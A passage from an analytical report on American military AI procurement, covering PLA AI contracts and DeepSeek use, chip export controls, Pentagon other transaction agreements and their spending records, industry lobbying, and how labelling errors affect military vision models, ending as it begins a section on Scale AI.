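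The PLA published 1,039 AI-related awards between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20% (the study itself gives 16%). Their disclosed value rose by 12.5%. This growth is slower than one would expect of the "wartime arms race" that Hegseth attributes to America's adversaries, though classified purchases may have grown faster. Wang's figure of 81 contracts in a year looks low, since by CSET's broad definition the PLA awards more than a thousand a year, most of them small.

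### What the PLA asks for

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the same two years. One was for a system to control over 80 aircraft at once across more than 200 miles. Others were for software to find ships and submarines, choose targets, make deepfakes and predict social unrest from news and social media. Many targeted American strengths at sea and in space. The PLA may want software that advises commanders partly because it has long doubted its officers' judgement.

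Many of the requests set deadlines of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign of rapid experimentation and a reason for the Pentagon to reform its own buying. These deadlines are some of the best public evidence that China moves quickly. But the budgets were mostly small and none of the requests was for a major weapons system, so they should be compared with American prototypes, for which DIU also signs contracts in months. Many requests also exclude companies less than three years old, which would shut out many start-ups.

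A deadline in a request also doesn't prove that anything was delivered, and Probasco and colleagues say they don't know which requests led to working systems. The documents are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually, so other researchers cannot easily check how they were interpreted.

### DeepSeek and other Chinese models

Most Chinese labs publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026). A PLA contractor can therefore download a model and adapt it without asking its developer, whereas the Pentagon needs Anthropic's agreement to use Claude.

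The PLA has shown interest in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published in October 2025, found dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months that called for tools built on them. Private firms won most of the contracts. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a request from August 2025 for a DeepSeek system to translate, answer questions and analyse flight paths. Another unit wanted DeepSeek in a system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. A third, in Anhui province, wanted it in a cyber training range capable of "intelligent attack".

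Military researchers have also written much about DeepSeek, and some are sceptical. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology wrote that training it takes about 40% less energy than training a model of GPT-4's class. This is hard to check because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size or energy use. Researchers elsewhere in the PLA warned that one version sometimes gave unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Evaluators at defence institutes complained that the tests used samples too small to support firm conclusions.

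There is much less evidence of actual use. A senior engineer at a state aircraft institute, who helped develop two Chinese fighters, said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek in its research. The Jamestown Foundation mentions pilot projects but calls adoption "nascent". Neither Jamestown nor CSET documents a DeepSeek system in service that commands troops or selects targets. Maven, by comparison, is in wide use and has already been used in a war. Chinese secrecy explains some of the difference, and China has fought no recent war that might have revealed such a system.

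### The gap between models

In December 2026 the strongest public models are American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. Epoch AI, a research group, measures how long Chinese developers take to match each American advance on a combined score from many tests. In January 2026 it put the average delay since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. Luong finds that Chinese labs have narrowed the gap despite having much less computing power. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers whose systems it considers a serious challenge to American security.

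The premise that China is close is therefore true of models, but a lead of a few months matters less to an army than to a lab. Defence money takes so long to approve that a military quickly fielding last year's model may be better equipped than one still waiting for this year's. Probasco and colleagues likewise warn that America's lead in models does not guarantee that its military will lead in using them. This supports Wang's emphasis on adoption and makes the lack of evidence about Chinese adoption more important.

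### Chip controls

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best of them, and since 2022 the US government has restricted their sale to China. McFaul and Bresnick argue that these restrictions slow the PLA by holding back the civilian labs whose models it uses and by denying it chips of its own. They report hundreds of requests since 2023 for advanced American-designed AI hardware. In May 2025, for example, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen restricted Nvidia H100 chips for research using models from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

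Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips and doesn't need them. Some PLA units have evidently requested them anyway, though many other requests insist on Chinese hardware, and McFaul and Bresnick cannot say how many American chips the PLA obtains. Sixteen chips are far easier to smuggle than the thousands needed to train a large model. If the export controls hamper the PLA, it is probably mainly by slowing the civilian labs, and even then the PLA can keep using every model those labs have already published.

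In December 2025 the Trump administration made it possible to sell the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, to China under licence. Chinese labs had also been renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which gave them computing power without importing chips, but a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tightened controls on this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported, from unnamed sources, that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses such access entirely. If that is right, rented chips have done much to keep Chinese labs close behind American ones, and the gap may widen in 2027.

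### Beijing's stated policy and talks with Washington

The Chinese government presents itself as a force for restraint. In a position paper submitted to the United Nations in December 2021, it urged countries, especially large ones, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, and said that weapons must remain under human control. It did not renounce military AI, so its purchases of such systems do not contradict the paper. The PLA's ambition to surpass the US military is harder to reconcile with the paper, as is the "dominance" that Hegseth promises in his strategy.

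Talks between the United States and China have achieved little. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. At an international summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration of principles, but the United States and China did not, Reuters reported. Two months later McFaul and Bresnick noted reports that chip restrictions might be part of the negotiations when Trump met Xi in Beijing in May. Bargaining over chips would not in itself set limits on military AI. Probasco and colleagues think binding limits are unlikely, but they recommend talks about software that advises commanders, because an army that relies on it too heavily could misread a crisis and escalate.

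### "Five to six times faster"

In 2022 Major General Cameron Holt, the head of contracting for the US Air Force, told a conference on contract pricing that China was "about five to six times faster than us in acquisition". He introduced the claim with "I would tell you anecdotally", according to the blog Acquisition Talk's *China’s weapons acquisition cycle 5-6x faster than the United States* (2022). Holt, who was about to retire, added that China spends one dollar for every 20 the United States spends to get the same capability. The blog gives no data for either ratio.

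That July, TWZ's *China Acquiring New Weapons Five Times Faster Than U.S. Warns Top Official* spread the claim without the word "anecdotally". By February 2023, *The U.S. Defense Industrial Base Is Not Prepared for a Possible Conflict* (Jones, 2023) was attributing the same ratio to "some U.S. government estimates". *Rebuilding the Arsenal of Democracy* (Jones and Palmer, 2024) kept that wording, but its web summary, *China Outpacing U.S. Defense Industrial Base* (Jones), stated the ratio as fact.

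The claim's meaning became less clear as it was repeated. Holt was describing how quickly China completes the acquisition process. Jones wrote of the rate at which China acquires high-end weapons, which could also mean how many it buys in a year. A country can take twelve years to develop a warship and then build many of them. China's shipbuilding capacity, which Jones and Palmer put at roughly 230 times America's, is a real advantage in quantity, but faster contracting for software would not reduce it.

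Other estimates of the gap in development time are much smaller. In 2018 Mike Griffin, then the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said that the United States took an average of 16 years to turn an idea into a working capability and China fewer than seven, according to Acquisition Talk's *China iterates twice as fast through military development and fielding cycles* (2021). That makes China a little over twice as fast. Curriden found that major Chinese programmes generally take ten to 15 years, broadly the same as American ones, whereas Holt's ratio implies that they would take two or three. China's Y-20 transport aircraft took about 17 years, and even the J-15 carrier fighter, a very high priority, took 11 to 13.

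Curriden adds that some Chinese programmes, perhaps including the DF-17 hypersonic missile, may have gone faster, and that public sources are not enough to tell which country is faster overall. His findings cover ships, aircraft and missiles, and he warns that they may not apply to software, so the evidence is weakest for the comparison that matters most to military AI.

In RAND's *A Comparative Analysis of Choices and Trade-Offs in U.S. Department of Defense*, Predd, Peters and colleagues (2026) start from the view that the Pentagon modernises more slowly than the PLA. They set out a method for finding out why by comparing pairs of American and Chinese programmes. Their hypotheses concern how each side sets priorities, matches requirements and money to them, and weighs schedule against cost and performance.

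Holt mainly blamed the way Congress ties money to named programmes years in advance. "If we don't change our resourcing system, none of the rest of it matters," he told the conference. Even if his ratio were correct, it would be a better argument for letting officials move money between projects, which Sankar also wants, than for lighter contracts or less testing.

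## How purchasing rules and spending have changed

Holt blamed the budget process, but Congress and the Pentagon have mostly changed the contracts. Their main tool is the other transaction agreement, often paired with a commercial solutions opening, in which officials publish a problem and companies propose solutions. The agreement's name comes from the title of a statute on "transactions other than contracts and grants". NASA signed the first ones in the 1950s, during the space race with the Soviet Union. Congress gave the same power to DARPA in 1989 and later to the whole Pentagon.

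### From a problem to a production order

In a commercial solutions opening, a service describes only its problem, for example that small drones get lost when an enemy jams their satellite navigation, without writing a detailed requirement. The start-up that makes navigation software for drones replies with a short paper, slides or a video demonstration. As the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists explains, officials judge each pitch on its merits rather than by formal criteria set beforehand, and they can choose several companies.

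The officials and the company then write the agreement together, starting from a "blank sheet of paper", as GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) puts it. (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal spending for Congress.) The two sides can negotiate who owns the software, when the company gets paid and who may end the deal. They can also exchange drafts, whereas the rules for an ordinary competition generally restrict direct contact with bidders.

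The start-up then builds a prototype. The legal definition of a prototype includes a proof of concept or a new military use of commercial technology, so the start-up may only have to adapt software it already sells. If the prototype succeeds, the service can order production from the same company without another competition, through either a standard contract or a second other transaction agreement. The company must have won the prototype work competitively, but a commercial solutions opening counts as a competition, so one round of pitches can lead to a very large order years later.

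This last step dates from the defence act for fiscal 2016, which became law in November 2015. Lauren Dailey, the DIU procurement specialist, noticed the provision, which takes up fewer than 150 words in an act of more than 500 pages, and DIU built its way of buying around it. Contrary to the Bulletin's conclusion, this only partly averts the valley of death. The start-up no longer has to win a second competition or wait while losing bidders protest, but the service still needs production money. If the service's budget has no suitable line when the prototype succeeds, the company waits for one, as before.

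Several protections for the government disappear along the way, unless officials negotiate them back in.

| | Standard contract | Other transaction agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | The Competition in Contracting Act applies | The act does not apply, though officials must compete prototype work as far as practicable |
| Prices | Suppliers certify their costs on some large contracts | Suppliers disclose only what the agreement requires |
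| Rights to software and data | Standard clauses apply | Both sides negotiate |
| Ending the deal | The government can end it alone, and the supplier usually cannot | Some agreements let the supplier leave too |
| Disputes | The Contract Disputes Act applies | The act does not apply |
| Losing bidders | They can protest | It is unclear how far they can protest |

The loss of certified costs matters less for AI than the table suggests. Congress passed the Truth in Negotiations Act in 1962 after learning that defence firms were overcharging. The act requires suppliers to certify their cost and pricing data when there is too little competition to keep prices down. But Congress has raised the contract value at which this rule applies from $100,000 to $10 million, and it has exempted commercial products and companies that do not usually work for the military. Toh and Ayoub report that the vast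 majority of Pentagon contracts now require no certified data. The Pentagon bought its Maven Smart System licences under the commercial exemption, so Palantir avoided the requirement without needing an other transaction agreement.

That exemption is based on the assumption that ordinary customers keep prices reasonable, but few of them buy software for choosing targets on a classified network. Toh and Ayoub give the example of Honeywell, which doubled the price of the Chinook helicopter's engine after the Pentagon classed the engine as a commercial item.

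Congress allows a prototype agreement only if a "nontraditional" contractor or non-profit research institution takes a significant part, all the main participants are small or nontraditional firms, the supplier shares the cost, or a senior official approves an exception. But "nontraditional" covers any company, including Microsoft, that has done no defence work under the full federal cost accounting standards in the past year.

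### The 2025 directives

Soon after taking office, Hegseth made commercial solutions openings and other transaction agreements the default for programmes on the software acquisition pathway, a route for delivering software quickly and in stages. His memorandum of 6 March, the Department of Defense's *Directing Modern Software Acquisition to Maximize Lethality* (2025), complained that the Pentagon had struggled to move from a process built around hardware to one built around software. DefenseScoop's *Hegseth issues edict on DOD software acquisition* (2025) shows that officials already had the powers he told them to use. Lopez and Shinego's official news story, *Modern Software Acquisition to Speed Delivery, Boost Warfighter Lethality*, gave the reason as the risk of falling behind adversaries who exploit new technology better.

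In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that gave commercial products first preference in defence purchasing and expressed a general preference for other transaction agreements. On 7 November, Hegseth announced the Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* in a speech at the National War College. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said. The strategy makes commercial products the default for purchases and calls for using other transaction agreements, where appropriate, for prototypes and follow-on production. The department also promises to apply the Truth in Negotiations Act less often and to rely on competition to control cost and quality.

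Crowell & Moring's *Highlighting Key Takeaways from the Pentagon Acquisition Transformation Strategy* (2025) lists three memoranda that came with the speech, and Hegseth used them to rename the Defense Acquisition System the Warfighting Acquisition System. More important in practice, under one of them the under secretary for acquisition would soon require other transaction agreements, or other contracts outside the standard rules, whenever feasible, according to JD Supra's *The Rise of OTA in Defense Contracting, Part 5*.

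Congress also widened the powers in the defence act for fiscal 2026, allowing other transaction agreements for building and repairing military facilities, as Holland & Knight (2026) report. The act also put senior buyers in charge of portfolios of related projects instead of single programmes, so they can shift money and schedules more easily. Of all these changes, the move to portfolios comes closest to what Holt wanted. The Pentagon has begun to use alternative buying methods for nuclear and strategic weapons, including a sea-launched, nuclear-capable cruise missile, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon, Congress Push Military Acquisition Changes*.

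Kwastel and Murphy (2026), in *Expanding Other Transaction Authority*, a paper from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, argue that the Pentagon should be able to buy finished commercial products through other transaction agreements without a research or prototype stage. This is reasonable for mature products, since officials otherwise have to present an ordinary purchase as an experiment. A bill called the FoRGED Act proposed a similar change. But contracting officials warned GAO that without a prototype stage the Pentagon would lose its chance to check whether the technology meets its needs. Losing that check would be a serious problem for AI, because a model that works well for a commercial customer such as a bank may fail in combat.

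Kwastel and Murphy also point out that the Pentagon's regulation is narrower than the statute and allows prototype agreements only for weapons. In *Telesto Group v. United States*, a case about an Army business system, the Court of Federal Claims remarked in a footnote that a challenge on this ground might have succeeded, but the losing bidder had not raised it. Until the Pentagon repeals the regulation, as Kwastel and Murphy recommend, other losing bidders could make this argument against purchases of office software.

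### What the spending records show

Most of the growth in these agreements came before 2025. The Pentagon committed $2.1 billion to prototype agreements in fiscal 2017, less than 1% of its contract obligations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* (2019). GAO, which also counts production agreements and adjusts for inflation, found that obligations rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to nearly $17 billion in 2021. The 2021 total includes $3.4 billion that the Army spent on the Covid-19 response. Obligations then fell to about $12 billion in 2022 and rose to just over $18 billion in 2024.

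The Bulletin also reports about 1,700 awards in 2019 and 7,400 agreements in 2024, but gives no source. The two figures may not measure the same thing, so the dollar totals are a safer guide to growth. GovWin IQ's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* (2025) reports 1,879 actions in one quarter of fiscal 2024 and 1,979 in the next, including changes to existing agreements. A full year at that rate would come to about 7,700, so the Bulletin's 2024 figure probably includes changes too.

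Hegseth's March 2025 memorandum had little visible effect at first. GovWin IQ said it appeared "stillborn" after comparing the quarter in which he signed it with the next one. That is a little harsh, since by the firm's counts the number of actions rose by 220 between those quarters, compared with 100 a year earlier. But spending rose only from about $3.8 billion to $4.0 billion. GovSpend's *Other Transactions (OTs)* puts the total for the federal government in fiscal 2025 at $18.3 billion, slightly less than the year before.

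GovWin IQ found even less interest in commercial solutions openings. Army spending on them fell from $18.4 million to $3.8 million between the two quarters, and the Navy spent nothing in the second. These amounts are so small compared with DIU's budget that they probably exclude other transaction agreements that began with such an opening.

According to GovWin IQ's *Trends in Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority, FY 2023-2025* (2026), the Pentagon made 2,797 other transaction awards for information technology in fiscal 2025, up from 2,125 two years earlier, but spent slightly less on them. Spending on AI and machine learning through these agreements has fallen from a peak of $1.3 billion in fiscal 2023. The Pentagon also buys AI through standard contracts, so its total spending on AI may still have risen.

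Nobody can say how many of the prototypes led to equipment in use. GAO found that the Pentagon tracks production orders placed through other transaction agreements, but not those placed through standard contracts. For its fiscal 2023 report to Congress, the Pentagon asked its contracting staff to list the standard contracts by hand. They listed 48, but only seven were standard production contracts. Officials blamed a data field they had left out of the request. The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations for better records, but its inspector general had already found similar gaps in 2021 and 2022. The annual reports to Congress are not public.

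The records also give little information about who does the work. Half the prototype money from fiscal 2021 to 2024 went through consortia, groups of companies and universities that a management firm runs for the government. One such firm, Advanced Technology International, is recorded as receiving $15.5 billion, most of which it passed on to members. Toh and Ayoub say that the big arms manufacturers have received most of the money spent through other transaction agreements. GAO's figures can't confirm or refute this, because they show that $8.2 billion, or 13% of the four-year total, went directly to Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, L3Harris and Raytheon, but not how much more those companies received through consortia.

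### Speed and sweetheart deals

Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon purchasing under President Obama, encouraged other transaction agreements in some cases, but he told the Bulletin that they are a perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals. Besides corruption, he sees a more ordinary risk that officials write a poor contract and then cannot hold the company to account.

A deal from September 2026 shows how much now depends on how contracts are drafted. Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon partners with venture studio to pilot shared services contract model*, describes an other transaction agreement worth up to $100 million in its first year between the CDAO and Red Cell Partners, a venture firm whose partners include Mark Esper, a former defence secretary. Companies that Red Cell owns or backs will offer the Pentagon AI tools at no initial charge. If a tool lets the Pentagon cancel an existing contract,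 for example with a consultancy, the company keeps part of the saving and can sell further services. Taxpayers pay nothing if the tools do not work, but the company's share depends on how the two sides measure a saving, and the company has reason to estimate it generously. This is not evidence of wrongdoing, but Kendall's concern about weak terms would matter in an agreement like this.

GAO's interviews provide some evidence that these agreements save time. Officials said that hearing proposals in person saved one project more than three months, and that internal reviews took at least two months less than for standard contracts. But awarding an agreement took anywhere from about one month to 16 months. The Pentagon's guide says it is a myth that these agreements are always faster, because negotiating every term can take longer than using standard terms.

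Ten of the 18 weapon systems GAO studied, all of which began with other transaction agreements for prototypes, had moved or planned to move to standard contracts for production. Officials wanted to see suppliers' costs and to keep the government's right to end a contract. One official who had signed a production agreement thought the government would have got a better price under a standard contract. Army leaders told some officials that their programmes were too expensive for an other transaction agreement.

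However, GAO chose missile, artillery and satellite programmes, and the officials it interviewed thought that production agreements suit commercial products better. Software purchases can also go badly. The Pentagon used these agreements for a background-check system that it had planned to deploy fully in 2019, but the system ran late. By April 2025 the agency responsible had committed $324 million to the production agreement. Officials told GAO that a well-written agreement cannot make up for poor planning.

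The lighter rules are supposed to attract companies that would otherwise stay away, as well as speed up purchasing. The best evidence on this comes from *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023). Andrew Bowne, a military lawyer, searched business databases for American AI firms with products that the armed forces might use. He invited 370 firms to complete a survey, and 111 did. About half were at an early stage of funding, and 23% had never carried out a Pentagon contract. He then interviewed 15 of the respondents at length, choosing them to cover a range of sizes, locations and experience.

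Although 76% of the firms had a positive or very positive opinion of the Pentagon, 88% agreed at least somewhat that competing for its contracts was slower and harder than competing for commercial ones. The work also cost more to carry out, according to 79%, and fewer than 5% found the process simple. When Bowne asked what mattered in a contract, 96% rated discussing the problem with the customer beforehand as very or extremely important, 86% said the same of a quick award, and 83% of the chance to negotiate intellectual property. An other transaction agreement can offer all three.

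Ethical objections were less common than the protests at Google might suggest. About 65% of the firms were comfortable with the Pentagon using their product for lethal purposes, and 11% were not. Bowne concluded from the survey and interviews that difficulty and cost deterred firms more than ethical concerns did.

His results support simpler contracts, but they are weaker evidence for other transaction agreements specifically. He asked whether firms would prefer a standard contract, and 39% disagreed, 14% agreed and 47% had no view. He left that question out of his analysis because many respondents did not know enough about the two types of contract. The respondents were volunteers who knew that Bowne worked for the Pentagon, and firms that wanted nothing to do with it had little reason to answer. By February 2021 he had already written about choosing the interviewees, so the answers probably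 predate ChatGPT and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Most importantly, the survey records opinions, so it cannot show that more firms would sell to the Pentagon under lighter rules. Most firms in the sample were already selling to it under the existing rules.

### Who asked for the changes

Technology companies and their investors had asked for wider use of other transaction agreements for years. Eric Schmidt praised them to Congress in 2018 and recommended them in 2019 as chair of a Pentagon advisory board. In 2023 Sankar told a Senate subcommittee that the Pentagon should become more comfortable with them, and an industry group, the Software in Defense Coalition, made a similar request in a letter to senators. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz promoted the agreements in 2025.

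They also spent more on political influence. The Bulletin examined nine AI companies that had recently won awards from the CDAO or owned a large stake in a company that had. Their spending on defence lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Between 2022 and 2024, the companies and their employees increased their campaign contributions to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy by about 60%.

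According to Toh and Ayoub, Palantir spent $4.4 million on lobbying in 2025, about double its 2020 figure, and Anduril spent $1.7 million, about triple. Lockheed Martin and RTX spent more, $11.7 million and $10.6 million, though slightly less than in 2020. But the newer companies spent much more relative to their defence revenue. For every $1,000 of defence revenue in 2025, Palantir spent nearly $5 on lobbying and Anduril nearly $2, compared with about 30 cents for RTX and 15 cents for Lockheed Martin. The comparison is rough because some of Palantir's lobbying concerns its other government business.

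Several people from the industry now hold office. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, was an executive at Scale AI. Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, co-founded a private equity firm that invests heavily in Pentagon suppliers. Michael Obadal moved from Anduril to become under secretary of the Army, a job that includes responsibility for Army purchasing. Toh and Ayoub report that he has promised to stay out of most decisions affecting Anduril's finances and to give up his remaining shares. The Bulletin mentions no such promise from Feinberg, though senior appointees normally sign an ethics agreement before the Senate confirms them.

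In 2025 the Army also commissioned four technology executives, including Sankar, as lieutenant colonels in its reserve to advise on AI. The Army says they will have no part in its contracts with companies. That addresses the most obvious conflict of interest, but Toh and Ayoub note that the executives' advice could still lead the Army to use more of their companies' products. In the summer of 2026 the Pentagon appointed the investor Marc Andreessen and Palantir's Theo Wold to its Defense Policy Board, another advisory body. Recusing advisers from contracts does little to prevent conflicts over general advice, since a recommendation to buy more commercial software benefits Palantir without naming it.

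### Old and new contractors

The older manufacturers still receive far more money than the newer companies. By Toh and Ayoub's count, Lockheed Martin earned $76 billion from defence contracts in fiscal 2025 and RTX earned $35 billion. Anduril earned $912 million and Palantir $903 million, which together is about 2.4% of Lockheed Martin's total.

Anduril's and Palantir's defence revenue is growing quickly, though the usual figures exaggerate the pace. Between fiscal 2016 and 2025, median annual growth was 143% for Anduril and 54% for Palantir, but those medians include years when a few contracts could double a company's revenue. Anduril's defence revenue rose from $27 million in 2019 to $912 million in 2025, an average of 80% a year. Palantir's has grown by an average of 34% a year since 2011, when it was $15 million. At that rate, Palantir would need about 15 more years to reach what Lockheed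 Martin earned in 2025.

The Pentagon set aside more than $5.8 billion in the last fiscal year for work by the nine AI companies in the Bulletin's count, which include larger technology firms. That was about 0.6% of a budget of nearly $1 trillion. Contract ceilings suggest that spending will grow further. In 2025 the Army combined 75 Palantir contracts into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years, and four frontier labs signed agreements worth up to $200 million each. Even if the Army spent the full $10 billion, the agreement would bring Palantir an average of $1 billion a year.

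Venture investment in defence technology rose from about $27 billion in 2024 to $49 billion in 2025, according to PitchBook data cited by the Bulletin. The 2025 total was about 27 times the combined defence revenue of Palantir and Anduril that year. A funding round in 2026 valued Anduril at $60 billion, twice its previous valuation. In February 2026 the stock market valued Palantir at $324 billion, more than four of the five largest primes, though Palantir also has many commercial customers. These valuations make sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly, which gives investors a strong interest in the Pentagon's budget and rules.

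The newcomers can grow without taking money from the primes. The Pentagon's budget for fiscal 2026 is $1 trillion, over 13% more than the year before. The increase of roughly $115 billion is about 60 times what Palantir and Anduril together earned from defence in 2025. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for 2026, and its fiscal 2027 request to expand Maven exceeds all of Palantir's 2025 defence revenue. Toh and Ayoub worry that a few large technology firms will take most of the new money. Smaller rivals such as the drone makers Saildrone and Shield AI already depend on Palantir for key parts of their technology.

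### Did rivalry with China cause the change?

If rivalry with China drove the new way of buying, the lighter rules should have come after concern about China, and they should apply mainly to things the United States would need in a war with China.

Some of the evidence fits the arms-race argument. When Carter founded DIU in 2015, his deputy Robert Work was promoting the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to outmatch China and Russia with AI and automation. Congress passed the follow-on production rule that year, and spending through other transaction agreements then grew about ninefold by fiscal 2021. GAO chose its 18 weapon systems from three areas in which at least four projects had used such agreements: air and missile defence, long-range artillery and missiles, and satellites. All three would matter in a war with China, but also in one with Russia.

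But complaints about slow buying are older than the fear of China. The Clinton-era law on commercial products came out of an earlier effort to deregulate defence buying, and on 10 September 2001 Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, said that burdensome rules were driving businesses away. The agreements have also spread to purchases unrelated to China, such as Covid vaccines, background checks, construction and Red Cell's cost-cutting tools. The Federal Aviation Administration and the National Science Foundation can also sign them, with fewer restrictions than the Pentagon faces.

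Commercial companies' lead in technology explains this spread better. A government that needs a product from a company with many other customers has to offer terms the company will accept, whether the product is a vaccine or a language model. Dailey gave this reason in a 2021 podcast about DIU's early years, and Bowne's survey supports it. It does not explain every case, since the lead contractors on most of GAO's 18 weapon systems were established firms such as Raytheon and Lockheed Martin, which know the standard rules well. For those projects, officials seem to have wanted speed and flexibility for their own sake.

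The main rise in spending through other transaction agreements came before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, so the war can't explain it. Such spending fell that fiscal year. The war has had more influence on what the Pentagon buys. Toh and Ayoub say it partly inspired American investment in drones, and Hegseth has ordered the Army to put drones in every division by 2027.

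Investors probably had little to do with the 2016 act either, because the Bulletin's nine companies were then spending less than a tenth as much on defence lobbying as they do now. They more plausibly influenced the 2025 directives, since Sankar and Andreessen Horowitz wanted roughly what Hegseth ordered, and people from the industry were by then taking up government posts. But Bowne, who had no product to sell, had also recommended broader use of these agreements. Proof would require drafts or correspondence showing that a company's request changed the text. The surge of venture money isn't proof, because investors may have been responding to the new policy as well as promoting it.

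The timing and breadth of the 2025 changes suggest that the administration dislikes regulation in general. It is also rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which covers civilian agencies as well as the Pentagon. Kwastel and Murphy defend repealing the Pentagon's rules on other transaction agreements partly because the administration wants fewer regulations overall. In December 2025, a month after Hegseth accepted more risk in purchasing for the sake of an arms race, the administration opened the way for Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China. Officials who believe America wins by spreading its technology can reconcile the two decisions, but a government that saw China's military AI as an urgent danger would more naturally have withheld the chips.

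On present evidence, rivalry with China helped to start the move to lighter purchasing rules, commercial leadership did more to spread it, and a deregulating administration made those rules the default. Researchers could test this better if the Pentagon had records showing which company did the work under each agreement, and what for. They could then check whether lighter rules spread fastest in the programmes most relevant to China. Another test would come if relations between Washington and Beijing improved. Rules that exist because of China should then lose support, but the Pentagon would probably still want to use other transaction agreements to repair its buildings.

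## How data-labelling companies became defence contractors

Scale AI began by labelling street scenes for developers of self-driving cars. The lighter purchasing rules have helped it sell its products across the Pentagon. A vision model like those in Maven learns what a truck looks like from thousands of images in which people have drawn boxes around trucks. Developers test the model on other images that people have labelled, so mistakes in the boxes can affect both what the model learns and how good it appears to be.

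### From an image to a detector

The images to be labelled include ordinary photographs, infrared images and synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. Radar pictures are hard to read without training, because vehicles appear as clusters of bright dots and tall objects seem to lean towards the sensor. Before labelling begins, the customer and the labelling firm write instructions that list the types of object and settle awkward cases, such as whether a burnt-out tank counts as a tank and whether the box around a half-hidden truck should cover only the visible half.

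On careful projects, two or more annotators label each image without seeing each other's work. Software compares their boxes and passes disagreements to a reviewer. Supervisors slip in images whose correct labels they already know, to catch careless work. Developers train the model on most of the labelled images and keep the rest for testing. They should divide the images by place or date, because two pictures of the same airfield on the same morning are nearly identical. A model that has memorised one will do well on the other.

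Suppose a truck measuring 9 metres by 3 appears in a satellite image in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres. The truck fills 30 by 10 pixels, and one annotator draws a tight box of 300 pixels around it. A second annotator includes the truck's shadow, which adds 6 pixels to the width, so the second box covers 30 by 16, or 480 pixels. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Here the smaller box lies entirely inside the larger one:

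IoU = 300 / 480 = 0.625

If the project requires an IoU of at least 0.7, the image goes to a reviewer, who finds that the instructions don't mention shadows and adds a rule. But if both annotators had mistakenly included the shadow, their IoU would have been 1, and nobody would have checked the image and found the mistake.

A detector trained on boxes that include shadows will learn to include them too. It would score 0.625 on a correctly labelled test image, which is a hit by the common threshold of 0.5 but a miss by a stricter one of 0.75. It would score a perfect 1 if the test image had the same labelling mistake, so a team that labels its training and test images under the same faulty instructions can't see the fault in its results.

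Mistakes about what an object is can do more damage. Imagine 1,000 similar training images of fuel tankers, 200 of which annotators have wrongly marked as missile launchers. For each image the detector gives a probability *p* that the vehicle is a launcher. A common training method imposes a penalty of −ln *p* when the label is "launcher" and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is "tanker". The average penalty is

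−0.2 ln *p* − 0.8 ln(1 − *p*)

and it is lowest when *p* is 0.2. If the detector can't tell the mislabelled images from the others, it will learn to give every tanker of this kind a 20% chance of being a missile launcher. A commander who is anxious not to miss a real launcher might ask to see every vehicle that scores above 15%, and the software would then flag all the tankers. Analysts can still reject them one by one, if they have time.

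### Why classified data need cleared workers

Commercial labelling is cheap partly because firms can send it to low-wage countries. Drawing a box around each of a million vehicles three times, at 30 seconds a box, takes 25,000 hours. That would cost $75,000 at $3 an hour, and $1.25 million at $50 an hour, a made-up but plausible rate for an American worker with a security clearance and a place in a secure building.

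The military can't save money by sending classified images to annotators abroad. An image can reveal how sharp a satellite's camera is or where a drone has flown, and the list of labels reveals what the military is looking for. Annotators therefore need security clearances, which generally require American citizenship and a background investigation that can take months.

The company needs a clearance too, and it can't apply without a government agency or an already cleared contractor as its sponsor. New firms struggle to get a clearance without classified work, which is hard to win without a clearance. Vincent (2026), in *DIU moves to prototype new contract model*, reports that DIU announced a plan in September 2026 to speed up clearances for start-ups. New software also has to be certified before it can run on classified networks. Breaking Defense (2026) describes a military planning experiment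 that used unclassified imitations of real data because certification might have taken months. This allowed six companies to take part.

The arms-race argument depends on commercial firms having technology the Pentagon lacks. A commercial labelling firm's software and quality checks are useful for classified work, but its large, cheap workforce abroad is not. This reduces the advantage of a firm like Scale over one that has always specialised in classified work.

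### Scale AI's defence business

Alexandr Wang and Lucy Guo founded Scale in 2016. Its early customers included Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, which needed people to mark cars, cyclists and kerbs in camera images and laser scans. The company later sold training data for language models to Google, Meta and OpenAI.

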